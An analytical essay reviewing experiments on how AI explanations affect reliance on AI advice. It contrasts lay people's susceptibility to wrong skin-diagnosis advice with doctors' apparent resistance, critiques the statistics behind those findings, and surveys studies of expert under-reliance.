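In their skin experiments, Xu and colleagues tested whether explanations lead people to follow bad advice, which ratings and comprehension tests cannot show. They included some wrong advice and randomly varied the explanation that came with it. They released the work as a preprint in December 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Zewe, non-experts trusted text explanations whether they were right or wrong, while clinicians tended to recognize the AI's mistakes.

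The experiments are fairly good evidence that text explanations make lay people more likely to adopt the AI's answer. They are much weaker evidence that doctors resist the AI's mistakes, mainly because the doctors got so few answers right on their own that those mistakes could not lower their accuracy much.

### Two tasks of very different difficulty

The 623 lay people first completed a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a list of warning signs of melanoma that starts with asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colors. Each person then looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The AI classified ten of the moles correctly and two incorrectly, which is close to its real accuracy.

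The 153 primary care doctors had practiced for six years on average, and their task was much harder. They saw a photograph of a skin problem and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, with help from an auto-complete list of 445 diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), a rash called pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease, or a rare cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The AI correctly diagnosed an average of 9.5 of the 12 cases. Another group of 320 medical students did the same task.

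Everyone saw the AI's advice with either a confidence score, a heat map, three similar cases or a text explanation, chosen at random. The order was also random. Some people decided on their own first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The others saw the advice with the photograph, decided, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Only the first group gave an unaided answer, so every before-and-after figure comes from them.

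Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to explain the moles to a lay person, but to explain the other conditions, which the doctors saw, to "a general medical expert with basic dermatology knowledge". The doctors' text was therefore already tailored to them, at least roughly. The experiments can't show how doctors would respond to text written for lay people, or vice versa.

The doctors also saw better advice than their AI would normally give. Its accuracy on the four main conditions, averaged across diseases, was only about 48%, but the researchers chose photographs that raised it to roughly 79%. The same AI would probably have helped the doctors much less in ordinary use.

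### How far lay people followed the AI

The AI's advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for cancer. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas (p = .553).

The improvement varied with the kind of support. (The last column is calculated from the first two.)

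| Support | Change when advice was right | Change when advice was wrong | Overall change | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

These figures are from the preprint. Columbia DBMI's article on the published version gives the same results for text explanations, rounded to 13% and 21%.

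Text explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. Their net effect was positive because the AI was right in ten of the twelve cases. The average person gained 10 × 0.134 = 1.34 correct answers across those ten cases and lost 2 × 0.211 = 0.42 across the other two, for a net gain of 0.92 answers out of 12, or 7.7 percentage points.

A less accurate AI would tip this balance. If the AI is right a share p of the time, the change in accuracy with text explanations is:

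13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

This comes to 7.7 points when p is 83.3%, and to zero when p is 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. Below that level, lay people would do better without AI.

The calculation assumes that people would follow a worse AI as readily as they followed this one, which may not be true. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to beat the AI on photographs with atypical or unexpected features, so if a worse AI made more mistakes of that kind, people would catch more of them. People who used a bad AI for months might also learn to distrust it. In either case, the true break-even point would be lower than 61%, but it would be higher if the worse AI's mistakes were more convincing.

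Compared with a confidence score, text explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they give better accuracy overall whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Any AI accurate enough to be worth using with a confidence score is right more often than that. Judged by accuracy alone, text explanations were therefore the best of the four for lay people, despite the extra mistakes. But accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as an unnecessary trip to the doctor, and most patients would consider the missed melanoma worse.

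Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that the AI hurts lay people more when it is wrong than it helps them when it is right. Wrong advice did change their accuracy more, but that doesn't mean they found it more persuasive, because they had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix. Suppose they would have been right about 70% of the time on both sets of photographs. With text explanations, right advice then corrected 13.4 ÷ 30, or about 45%, of the answers they would have got wrong, and wrong advice spoiled 21.1 ÷ 70, or about 30%, of those they would have got right.

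So lay people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. If they had followed both equally readily, the break-even point would have been 70%, the same as their own accuracy.

Compared with a bare confidence score, text explanations helped people more when the AI's advice was right and hurt them more when it was wrong, but neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p = .183 and p = .108). Both moved people toward the AI's answer, however, and the combined effect is significant. The gap between the results for right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with a confidence score, a difference of 11.3 points (p = .032). The preprint's main text gives this difference as 4.8 points (p = .035), but that figure matches the extra gain under right advice alone.

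This is reasonable evidence that text explanations make lay people more inclined to follow the AI. The evidence that text is more persuasive than heat maps or similar cases is weaker, because none of those comparisons was significant for right or wrong advice as a whole.

### Why the text about the mole was hard to catch

The AI misled people in several cases, including one in which it mistook a dysplastic nevus for a melanoma. The text cited the mole's asymmetry, border and color. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to make out, so the text would usually seem right to someone who checked it against the photograph.

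The instructions to GPT-4V made this more likely. Xu and colleagues told it to follow the ABCDE rule and list only criteria it was certain of, and they didn't ask for evidence against the diagnosis. They acknowledge that the wording may have led to a confident tone. The same model might have given a much less misleading explanation if they had asked for the best reasons on both sides.

The participants had also just learned the ABCDE rule, so the text listed the reasons they had been told to look for. People who had never heard of the rule might find the same list less convincing, but they would also have less to check it against. It's hard to guess whether they would do better or worse.

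Poor explanations could persuade people too. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people's accuracy improved by about 11 points more with text than with heat maps, and about 9 points more than with similar cases. Both differences were significant. The dermatologists agreed only moderately about which explanations were poor. Xu and colleagues think text persuades lay people because a fluent story is easier to follow than a heat map or a set of photographs.

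### Doctors gained least from text explanations

Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 points. The gains for each kind of support were:

| Support | First diagnosis right | One of three diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
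| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar cases | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction, but this is true only of their first diagnosis. When any of their three diagnoses counted, they did slightly better with heat maps. They did worst with text explanations on both measures.

Doctors' accuracy on the first diagnosis was 8.1 points lower with text explanations than with a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preprint gives the p-value as .268 in one place and .205 in another. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so text explanations could have greatly reduced the doctors' accuracy or slightly improved it.

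The researchers also did not test whether doctors and lay people responded differently to text explanations, which is the comparison that matters here. Their tables allow a rough version of that test. Compared with a confidence score, text explanations raised lay people's overall gain by 2.9 points and lowered doctors' by 8.1, a difference of 11 points. The standard error of that difference is about 6.6 points, which gives a p-value of about .10. This is weak evidence that the two groups respond differently, and the difference could also be due to the different tasks they were given.

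Explanations can also improve experts' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma using AI advice, with and without explanations. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless cases, was 79.9% with the advice alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). Performance improved for 34 of them, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22. This doesn't contradict the result for primary care doctors, because these doctors were specialists and saw a different kind of explanation. But it is evidence against the idea that experts in general are better off without explanations.

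### Whether the doctors resisted wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by only 0 to 2.1 points, whichever kind of support they had, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise instead of following the AI's mistakes, and Columbia DBMI also describes expertise as protection against such mistakes.

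But the doctors' accuracy had little room to fall (a floor effect), because they were right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Even if every doctor had adopted every wrong diagnosis the AI offered, their accuracy on those cases could have dropped by only about 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen about six times as far.

If the doctors had been as easy to mislead as lay people with text explanations, they would have given up 30% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, and their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 points. If 25 doctors saw text explanations after deciding, they would have received about 62 pieces of wrong advice in total, and would have had the right diagnosis beforehand in about seven of those cases. Giving up 30% of those seven would mean losing about two right answers, which is too small a change for an experiment of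 this size to detect reliably.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect most of the ways the AI could mislead a doctor. With only two options, a lay person who switches to the AI's wrong answer must have been right before. A doctor choosing among hundreds of diseases usually starts with a wrong diagnosis, and can swap it for the AI's wrong diagnosis without affecting accuracy. For example, a doctor might call a case of Lyme disease ringworm, then change the answer to pityriasis rosea because the AI suggested it. This counts as over-reliance under the definition based on final decisions, but the doctor appears to have resisted the AI because both diagnoses are wrong.

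The break-even calculation shows how little we can learn from accuracy here. Right advice helped the doctors and wrong advice did them no measurable harm, so the same formula implies that they would benefit from an AI that was right 1% of the time, which nobody should believe.

A better measure would compare how often the doctors typed in the AI's wrong diagnosis before and after seeing it. The researchers have everything the doctors typed, so they could calculate this from the existing data. The result might confirm that the doctors did ignore the AI's mistakes.

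The doctors had to name a disease from a photograph, without an examination or the patient's history, and the researchers had deliberately chosen conditions that doctors often miss on dark skin, so the low starting accuracy doesn't mean they were bad doctors. Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, describes another experiment in which people identified skin conditions from photographs. The control group was right 7.9% of the time, and the group with AI was right 22.8% of the time. Low scores seem to be normal when people have to name the condition themselves.

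The dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, by contrast, were right around 80% of the time, so wrong advice could have changed many correct answers. A task like theirs would be a much better test of whether experts resist wrong advice. The simplest improvement would be to give the primary care doctors the same moles, advice and text explanations as the lay people.

### People who ignore the AI can look deferential

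Xu and colleagues also counted the "deferential" people in each group, defined as those who misjudged every case where the AI's advice was wrong. Someone who follows all of the AI's advice would fit this definition, but someone who ignores it completely and happens to misjudge those cases might fit it too.

How often that happens depends on how accurate the person is without help. A lay person who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time will get both wrong-advice cases wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. For a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time, the probability is 0.885 × 0.885, or 78%. Some doctors had three such cases, which lowers it to 69%. (This assumes that the cases are independent and no harder than the rest.)

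About three-quarters of doctors would count as deferential even if they never looked at the AI's advice. Among doctors, the label is therefore mostly a sign that the task is hard, though among lay people it is a rough but usable sign of following the AI.

The same problem affects another finding, that people who deferred to the AI were worse at the task to begin with. Deferential lay people were 65.8% accurate without AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Zewe reports this as the most deferential users performing worst without AI.

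If everyone ignored the AI, and half of them were right 60% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, the label would apply to 16% of the weaker half and 4% of the stronger half. People with the label would average 64% accuracy, and everyone else would average 70.7%. This gap is also 6.7 points, even though nobody deferred to the AI.

The real participants clearly did follow the AI to some extent, since their answers changed when they saw it. But this comparison doesn't show that people who are bad at the task follow advice more, because being bad at the task is enough to get the label. They quite plausibly do, and that would be sensible if the advice is good.

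### What the medical students add

The medical students saw the same kinds of case as the doctors and answered in the same way. This removes the biggest problem with comparing doctors and lay people, which is that one group had two options and the other had hundreds. If students follow the AI more than doctors do, the number of options can't be the reason.

Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The result for correct advice is useful because people who start with near-zero accuracy have plenty of room to improve, so the floor effect doesn't hide who is following the AI. But following correct advice is a good thing, so this result suggests that students were more willing to listen to the AI and doesn't show that they were worse at noticing its mistakes.

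The main statistical test for wrong advice uses the deferential label. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found the label 6.7 points less common among doctors than among students (p = .037). It was 7.3 points less common among people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease than among the rest (p = .005).

A small difference in skill could account for the whole 6.7-point gap. If doctors are right 11.5% of the time without AI and students 7.8%, and all of them ignore the AI, then with two cases each where the AI's advice is wrong, the label would apply to 78.3% of doctors and 85.0% of students.

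The figures for years of experience don't show a steady trend, although Columbia DBMI says that resistance to the AI's mistakes scaled directly with clinical experience. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, the label was 16.4 points less common among those with 10 to 20 years (p = .024). The differences were smaller and not significant for those with more than 20 years (3.1 points less common) and those with less than one year (4.4 points less common).

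A short reasoning test was a more consistent predictor. It consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages if 10 printers take 10 seconds to print 10. With each additional point on the test, the label was 4.4 points less common (p < .001). Some of what looks like medical expertise in these results could be a habit of checking answers that seem obvious.

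The comparison with students also measures the effect of the advice more than the effect of the explanation. The test of deference combined all four kinds of support, so it can't show whether text explanations mislead students more than doctors. To find out, the researchers would have to compare how often people in each group adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis when given a text explanation and when given a confidence score.

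### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Lay people's ratings of their own confidence rose by about 1.9 points with text explanations, the same increase as with a confidence score. But when the AI was wrong, confidence was a worse guide to accuracy for people who had text explanations than for people with other kinds of support (p < .001). According to Zewe, text explanations made people more confident about their wrong answers.

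Among doctors, text explanations seemed to have the opposite effect. Without AI, doctors' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of .084 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). With text explanations, the correlation was significantly higher, at .494 (p = .018). When the AI was wrong, every kind of support except text weakened the relationship. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors thought harder because they were wary of the text.

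This is the most favorable result for giving doctors text explanations, but it probably comes from only about 26 doctors, judging by the p-value reported for the correlation of .494. With a sample that small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .13 to .74.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. If three doctors were right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time but said they were 70%, 80% and 90% confident, the correlation would be perfect, yet each would be overconfident by 50 percentage points. The result suggests that the more confident doctors were more often right, which helps when choosing between two doctors' opinions but is less useful to a single doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy.

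### Seeing the AI's answer first

Whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis could matter as much as the explanation. Those who see it first may never form an independent opinion to compare with it. Columbia DBMI reports that both lay people and doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first, and that the effect was particularly strong for doctors with text explanations.

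The preprint's claims about lay people are more cautious. Seeing the AI first made the deferential label 7.4 to 9.9 points more common, depending on the kind of support, but none of the four differences was significant on its own (p = .067 to .170). This caution seems excessive, because the four groups were made up of different people and all four differences are in the same direction. Averaging them gives an effect of about 9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 and a p-value of roughly .001.

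The deferential label is also less of a problem in this comparison than in the others. Who saw the AI first was decided at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who were labeled deferential just because they were wrong. The extra deferential cases are probably people who did follow the AI.

The evidence is weaker for doctors. With text explanations, the label was 19 points more common when doctors saw the AI first, but the difference falls to 12.1 points after adjusting for differences between the doctors (p = .150). With a confidence score, the order made no difference. Averaged across all four kinds of support, the difference was about 7.7 points (p ≈ .09). It's reasonable to suspect that order affects doctors too, but the claim that it affects them most with text explanations depends on a few people.

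Final accuracy was almost the same in either order, differing by 0.5 points for lay people (p = .650) and 2 points for doctors (p = .572). This is compatible with more deference when people saw the AI first, because deference helps in the many cases where the AI is right and hurts in the few where it is wrong. For example, a 3-point gain on each of ten cases with right advice would exactly cancel a 15-point loss on each of two cases with wrong advice.

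Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their own results give no evidence that this would make final diagnoses more accurate on average with an AI this accurate. The case for committing first is stronger when the AI is less reliable, or when the harm from its mistakes outweighs the benefit of its correct answers.

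## Why experts reject good advice, and when explanations win them over

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may keep defending it even when the AI is right. Researchers tend to expect this error, called under-reliance, from experts, and over-reliance from novices. In several experiments, trained or self-assured people do accept less advice. But the experiments rarely show that these people were better at the task than those who accepted more, so confidence rather than expertise may explain the difference.

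### Tutors who rejected more advice, but not more wisely

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge how tutors had praised students for solving a math problem. Effective praise credits the student's effort rather than talent, and is more specific than "good job". Everyone first took a short lesson on these rules.

They then judged 20 pieces of praise in each of five conditions: without AI, with a GPT-4 label marking the praise as effective or not, or with that label plus a text explanation, highlighting of the effective words, or both. The AI was right in 16 of every 20 cases. Over-reliance and under-reliance here are error rates in final decisions.

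| Support | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: online | Over-reliance: tutors | Over-reliance: online | Under-reliance: tutors | Under-reliance: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | (51.6%) | (53.6%) | (25.1%) | (22.3%) |
| Label only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and text | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
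| Label and both | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

(Nobody saw any advice in the first row, so the figures in parentheses are just people's error rates on the cases the AI got wrong and right.)

In every format, the tutors rejected more of the right advice than the online participants and followed less of the wrong advice. But they were no better at choosing which advice to reject. With the label alone, tutors rejected the AI's advice in about 4.7 of 20 cases, and 71% of those rejections were mistakes. Online participants rejected it in about 3.1 cases, and 69% of those rejections were mistakes.

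The tutors would have done better to defer to the AI when they disagreed with it. Judging by their answers without AI, they would have disagreed with it in about six of every 20 cases, and the AI would have been right in four of those six. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%, higher than either group's average in any format.

Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, since the trained group ended up less accurate. But even without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the online participants (p = .45), so they weren't experts in the sense of being better at this task. The opening lesson may have taught everyone most of what they needed. Tutors surely know things about teaching that a yes-or-no judgment of praise doesn't test. They were also much younger (22 on average, against 39), and age could affect how people treat AI advice.

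The evidence that AI helped the tutors less is weaker than the paper's title suggests. AI raised accuracy by about 2 points for tutors and 4 for online participants, averaged over the four formats, and the interaction was not significant (p = .341). However, that test seems to have treated each person's five scores as coming from five different people. This adds the differences between people to the noise, so the test could easily have missed a real interaction.

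Error rates are more useful than accuracy for comparing how the AI affected tutors and online participants. When the AI was right, it reduced errors by 7.0 points among tutors and 11.5 among online participants. When it was wrong, it added 18.0 and 26.0 points. The online participants therefore moved further toward the AI in both cases, as expected if tutors simply gave it less weight. Chen and colleagues report no test of whether the AI's effect differed between the groups in either case. They note that the groups differed significantly in some formats but not with text alone, but this isn't evidence that text eliminated the difference.

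Text explanations made people follow the AI more. Across both groups, they reduced under-reliance (p = .004) and increased over-reliance (p = .004), while highlighting had no significant effect on either. If anything, text affected the tutors more, lowering their under-reliance by 4.6 points and raising their over-reliance by 7.7, compared with about 1.8 and 4.5 points for the online participants. With groups this small, those differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that text persuades only novices.

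The tutors' accuracy rose by only about 2 points with text, and the effect was not significant. Text would have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 63% of the time, by the same break-even calculation as for the lay people judging moles. Tutors also took longer with text, spending 10.3 seconds on each case compared with 5.9 seconds with the label alone.

### People who believe they are experts

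Confidence without proven skill seems to be enough to make people reject good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. People chose, read the AI's advice, which was always good, along with a text explanation, and could then change their choice. The "experts" were the 30% or so who rated their own financial skill highest.

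When the AI had given advice on every decision, experts switched to the option it recommended in 38.2% of the final decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. This gap overstates the difference in under-reliance because the AI always recommended an option the person hadn't picked. If someone had already chosen one of the two good options, the AI advised them to take the other, and they lost nothing by refusing.

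Cases where an expert had started with a bad option are clearer. Experts who received advice every time accepted it in 56.7% of these cases early on and 41.4% later, though the decline was only marginally significant (p = .082). In the later cases, then, they rejected more than half of the advice that would have corrected a mistake, even though it came with an explanation. Nobody saw advice without an explanation, so rejection might have been even more common without one.

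A second group used an AI that gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the final two. Experts in the second group accepted 53.3% of it, 15 points more than experts who had received advice every time. Among the other participants, acceptance was 5 points lower in the second group, and the interaction was significant (p = .016). People who rate themselves highly may therefore be easier to persuade if the AI advises them less often.

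Wolczynski and colleagues think this is because weighing advice is tiring. Experts who got less advice did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 points, so the rest needs another explanation. People's opinion of their own skill predicted who would respond well to the AI that gave less advice, but how often they were right before seeing the advice did not.

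The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* had more claim to be experts, with an average of three years of competitive experience, and they rejected very little advice. By the study's count, they missed a chance to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time. In about half of the cases, they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, and they then took one of the AI's answers 96.3% of the time. They resisted advice when they had a reason to believe their own answer. Each team had two AI teammates, and when one of them agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time.

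Experts aren't the only people who give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compared those radiologists with the participants in its own experiment on AI advice and found the same underweighting in both groups.

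### Experts who followed less, and experts whom explanations moved

Most of the early experiments on this question used knowledge-based systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, had people assess a fictional company's loan application. The experts were 18 finance professionals who regularly made such decisions and averaged 13.3 years of experience. The novices were 27 students with a good grounding in accounting but no practical experience. Both worked in groups of three, giving six expert groups and nine novice groups.

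Each person first rated the company alone on six questions, such as its liquidity and the quality of its management, from 1 to 10. Then the groups agreed on joint ratings while using a program that analyzed the accounts and explained its conclusions. The program drew on the reasoning of six senior analysts. It didn't propose any ratings, so Nah and Benbasat measured how far each group ended up from the ratings those analysts had agreed on:

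D = |G₁ − S₁| + |G₂ − S₂| + … + |G₆ − S₆|

G is the group's rating on each question and S is the senior analysts' rating. A lower total means closer agreement.

Before using the program, the experts and novices were about equally far from the analysts (p = .53 for individuals). The novices then moved 4.3 points closer and the experts 1.7, which left the novices 4.9 points away and the experts 6.8, or about 0.8 and 1.1 points per question. The p-value for this final difference was .04 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about .09 in the usual two-tailed test.

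Despite the small number of groups, this is decent evidence that the experts changed their judgments less, but not that they made worse decisions. Nah and Benbasat measured agreement with the people whose reasoning was built into the program, so an expert with a sound objection would score worse than a student who accepted all the program's advice.

At least one expert had such an objection. The program had concluded that the company was accepting lower sales relative to its assets in exchange for higher profit margins. The expert agreed that sales were low but not that the company had traded one for the other, since the margins might come from better equipment and the low sales from bad management. A student might well have missed that distinction. Nah and Benbasat attribute the experts' resistance partly to how much of their self-image was invested in their judgments. That may be true of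 some of them, but this expert's objection was about cause and effect.

The experiment also can't show the effect of the explanations, because every group had them. No group worked without the program, so discussion alone may have produced some of the movement.

Insolvency professionals were more receptive. Arnold and others (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, had 146 of them make a complex judgment using a working knowledge-based system. The study classed the 64 partners and managers as experts and the 82 senior and junior staff as novices, though these novices knew far more about the subject than a lay person. Users followed the system's recommendations more when explanations were available.

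Novices preferred definitions and general guidance, which they could read before the system made its recommendation. Experts more often chose explanations of why the system recommended a course of action and what information it had used (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018, *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*). The more of these explanations experts read, the more they followed the recommendation.

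The experts chose what to read, so it is hard to tell whether the explanations caused them to follow the system more. Those already inclined to agree might have read the reasons more patiently, which would make the explanations look more effective than they were. But experts might also have opened an explanation because the recommendation looked wrong. In that case, the readers were more skeptical to begin with, and the explanations had a larger effect than it seems. Following the system more is also an improvement only if its recommendations were good.

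The loan and insolvency results are compatible, because experts can follow a system less than novices do and still follow it more than they would without an explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that explanations raise acceptance of good advice from 50% to 60% among experts and from 75% to 80% among novices. Experts would still accept good advice less often than novices, but explanations would have raised their acceptance by twice as many percentage points.

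### Explanations that put experts off

Explanations can also make knowledgeable people more suspicious. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who were deciding which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who received explanations of the AI's advice reported lower trust in it afterward and performed no better. Participants' remarks suggested that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's cutoff between safe and malicious domains may have raised doubts.

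A security analyst who cares mainly about who registered a domain, for example, may lose faith in an AI on learning that it relied mostly on the length of the name, even if length predicts malice quite well. But Roch and colleagues studied only people with domain knowledge, so it's unclear whether novices would have lost trust too. In contrast, experts in the experiment by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf gained trust.

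Lower trust may have been a good result if the participants had trusted the AI too much to begin with. But if their trust was about right, the explanations may have led them to reject good advice. The lack of improvement in performance is compatible with either, since rejecting more good advice can offset the benefit of rejecting more bad advice. Participants may also have trusted the AI less but kept following its advice.

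In the quiz matches, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, which suggests that experts respond to this kind of explanation. In one case, the first AI gave the same answer as the team, with 95% confidence, while the second gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the question's text, and switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

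This was sensible, because answers were more likely to be correct when their explanations cited evidence. But the researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, so the AI that cited clues may also have been better or had easier questions. Players gave explanations as the reason for only 4.4% of their decisions about revising an answer, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35.0% for their own knowledge.

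### When rejecting advice is justified

Whether a rejection is a mistake depends on what the person knows that the AI doesn't. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) gives an example, based on a real case, in which a student tells a college adviser that a medical condition keeps them from walking far. The adviser arranges a schedule with classrooms close together, and the student gets good grades. An algorithm with no record of the condition might have recommended a schedule that was useless to this student, even though it was excellent for most others.

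*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can know something useful without being more accurate than the algorithm overall. Suppose an algorithm makes the right recommendation for 80 of 100 students, and an adviser working alone would be right for 65. In five cases the adviser knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, and the algorithm is right in only one of those five. If the adviser overrides the algorithm only in those cases and gets all five right, accuracy rises to 84%, but it falls to 65% if the adviser overrides the algorithm whenever they disagree.

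So the adviser should ask whether a particular objection rests on something the AI didn't take into account. An explanation can help if it shows what information the AI used, as the insolvency experts' preferred explanations did. An adviser who saw that a recommendation was based on grades and course requirements would know that the algorithm had no information about the student's health. The explanation would then be useful because it gave the adviser a good reason to reject the advice.

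The tutors probably had little information of this kind, because the AI could read the same praise they could. People in other jobs often have more. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but not when they had the AI's predictions. The University of Melbourne's *Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research* reports that experiments did not support the expectation that novice insolvency practitioners could perform as well as experts by using an intelligent system, which suggests the experts had something the system couldn't supply.

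There is also evidence that professionals can be selective about which advice they reject. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is better evidence of good judgment than a low acceptance rate would be, because it compares how staff treated correct and incorrect scores.

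Without such a comparison, it's very hard to tell whether experts are rejecting too much advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one hospital system, where an AI flagged suspected blood clots in the lungs and marked them with a heat map. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the flags. They may have rejected too few, even though that rate looks like serious under-reliance.

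Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled figures showing that AI of this kind detects 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of scans without one. If 15 of every 100 patients scanned have a clot, the AI would flag about 13 of those 15, along with about 12 of the 85 who don't. Nearly half of its flags would be false, and a radiologist who rejected only 30% of them would be accepting some that were wrong. The AI in this hospital may have been more accurate, in which case some of the rejections were mistakes.

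By the second year the radiologists rejected only 12% of the flags. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, with no clear relationship to their years of experience.

Follow-up scans offer a little evidence but can't settle whether a radiologist was right to reject a flag. When patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the same disagreement never recurred. But only 3.8% of patients came back for a second scan, and a clot can shrink or form in that time.

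## When the advice is right but the explanation is wrong

An AI can give the right advice with a bad explanation. A knowledgeable user who notices that the explanation is bad may reject the advice too. A less knowledgeable user may accept both and make a good decision, but come away believing something false. Experiments with bird photographs, chest X-rays and buildings have each tested part of this.

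### Four combinations of advice and explanation

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) sorted an AI's bird identifications by whether the species was right and whether the explanation fitted that species. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scheme for chest X-rays and named the four combinations.

| Advice | Explanation | Example with similar photographs | Name |
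|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The AI recognizes a Magnolia Warbler and shows three Magnolia Warblers | Convincing |
| Right | Wrong | The AI recognizes a Nashville Warbler but shows a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart | Confusing |
| Wrong | Right | The AI calls a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler and shows three Orange-crowned Warblers | Misleading |
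| Wrong | Wrong | The AI calls a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler but shows three Tennessee Warblers | Revealing |

(The third example is invented. The others come from the bird experiment.)

In the bird experiment, a "wrong" explanation is one that doesn't match the AI's answer, regardless of the bird's actual species. The wrong explanation in the last row shows the correct species, so someone who knew warblers could work out the answer from it. Kayser and colleagues instead had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. By that standard, an explanation that supports a wrong diagnosis is still good if it is true, like the text that correctly called a harmless mole asymmetric.

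The best way to test whether people can judge an explanation is to pair right advice with a wrong explanation. When the advice is wrong, someone who rejects it may have noticed that the explanation was flawed or may simply have known the answer. When only the explanation is wrong, the ideal response is to accept the advice and reject the reason. Someone who accepts or rejects both together will either believe a bad reason or give up a good answer. The final answer shows whether someone gave up a good answer, but not whether they believed the bad reason, because people who believed it and people who ignored it both identify the bird correctly. Detecting that belief takes a separate test of what people learned.

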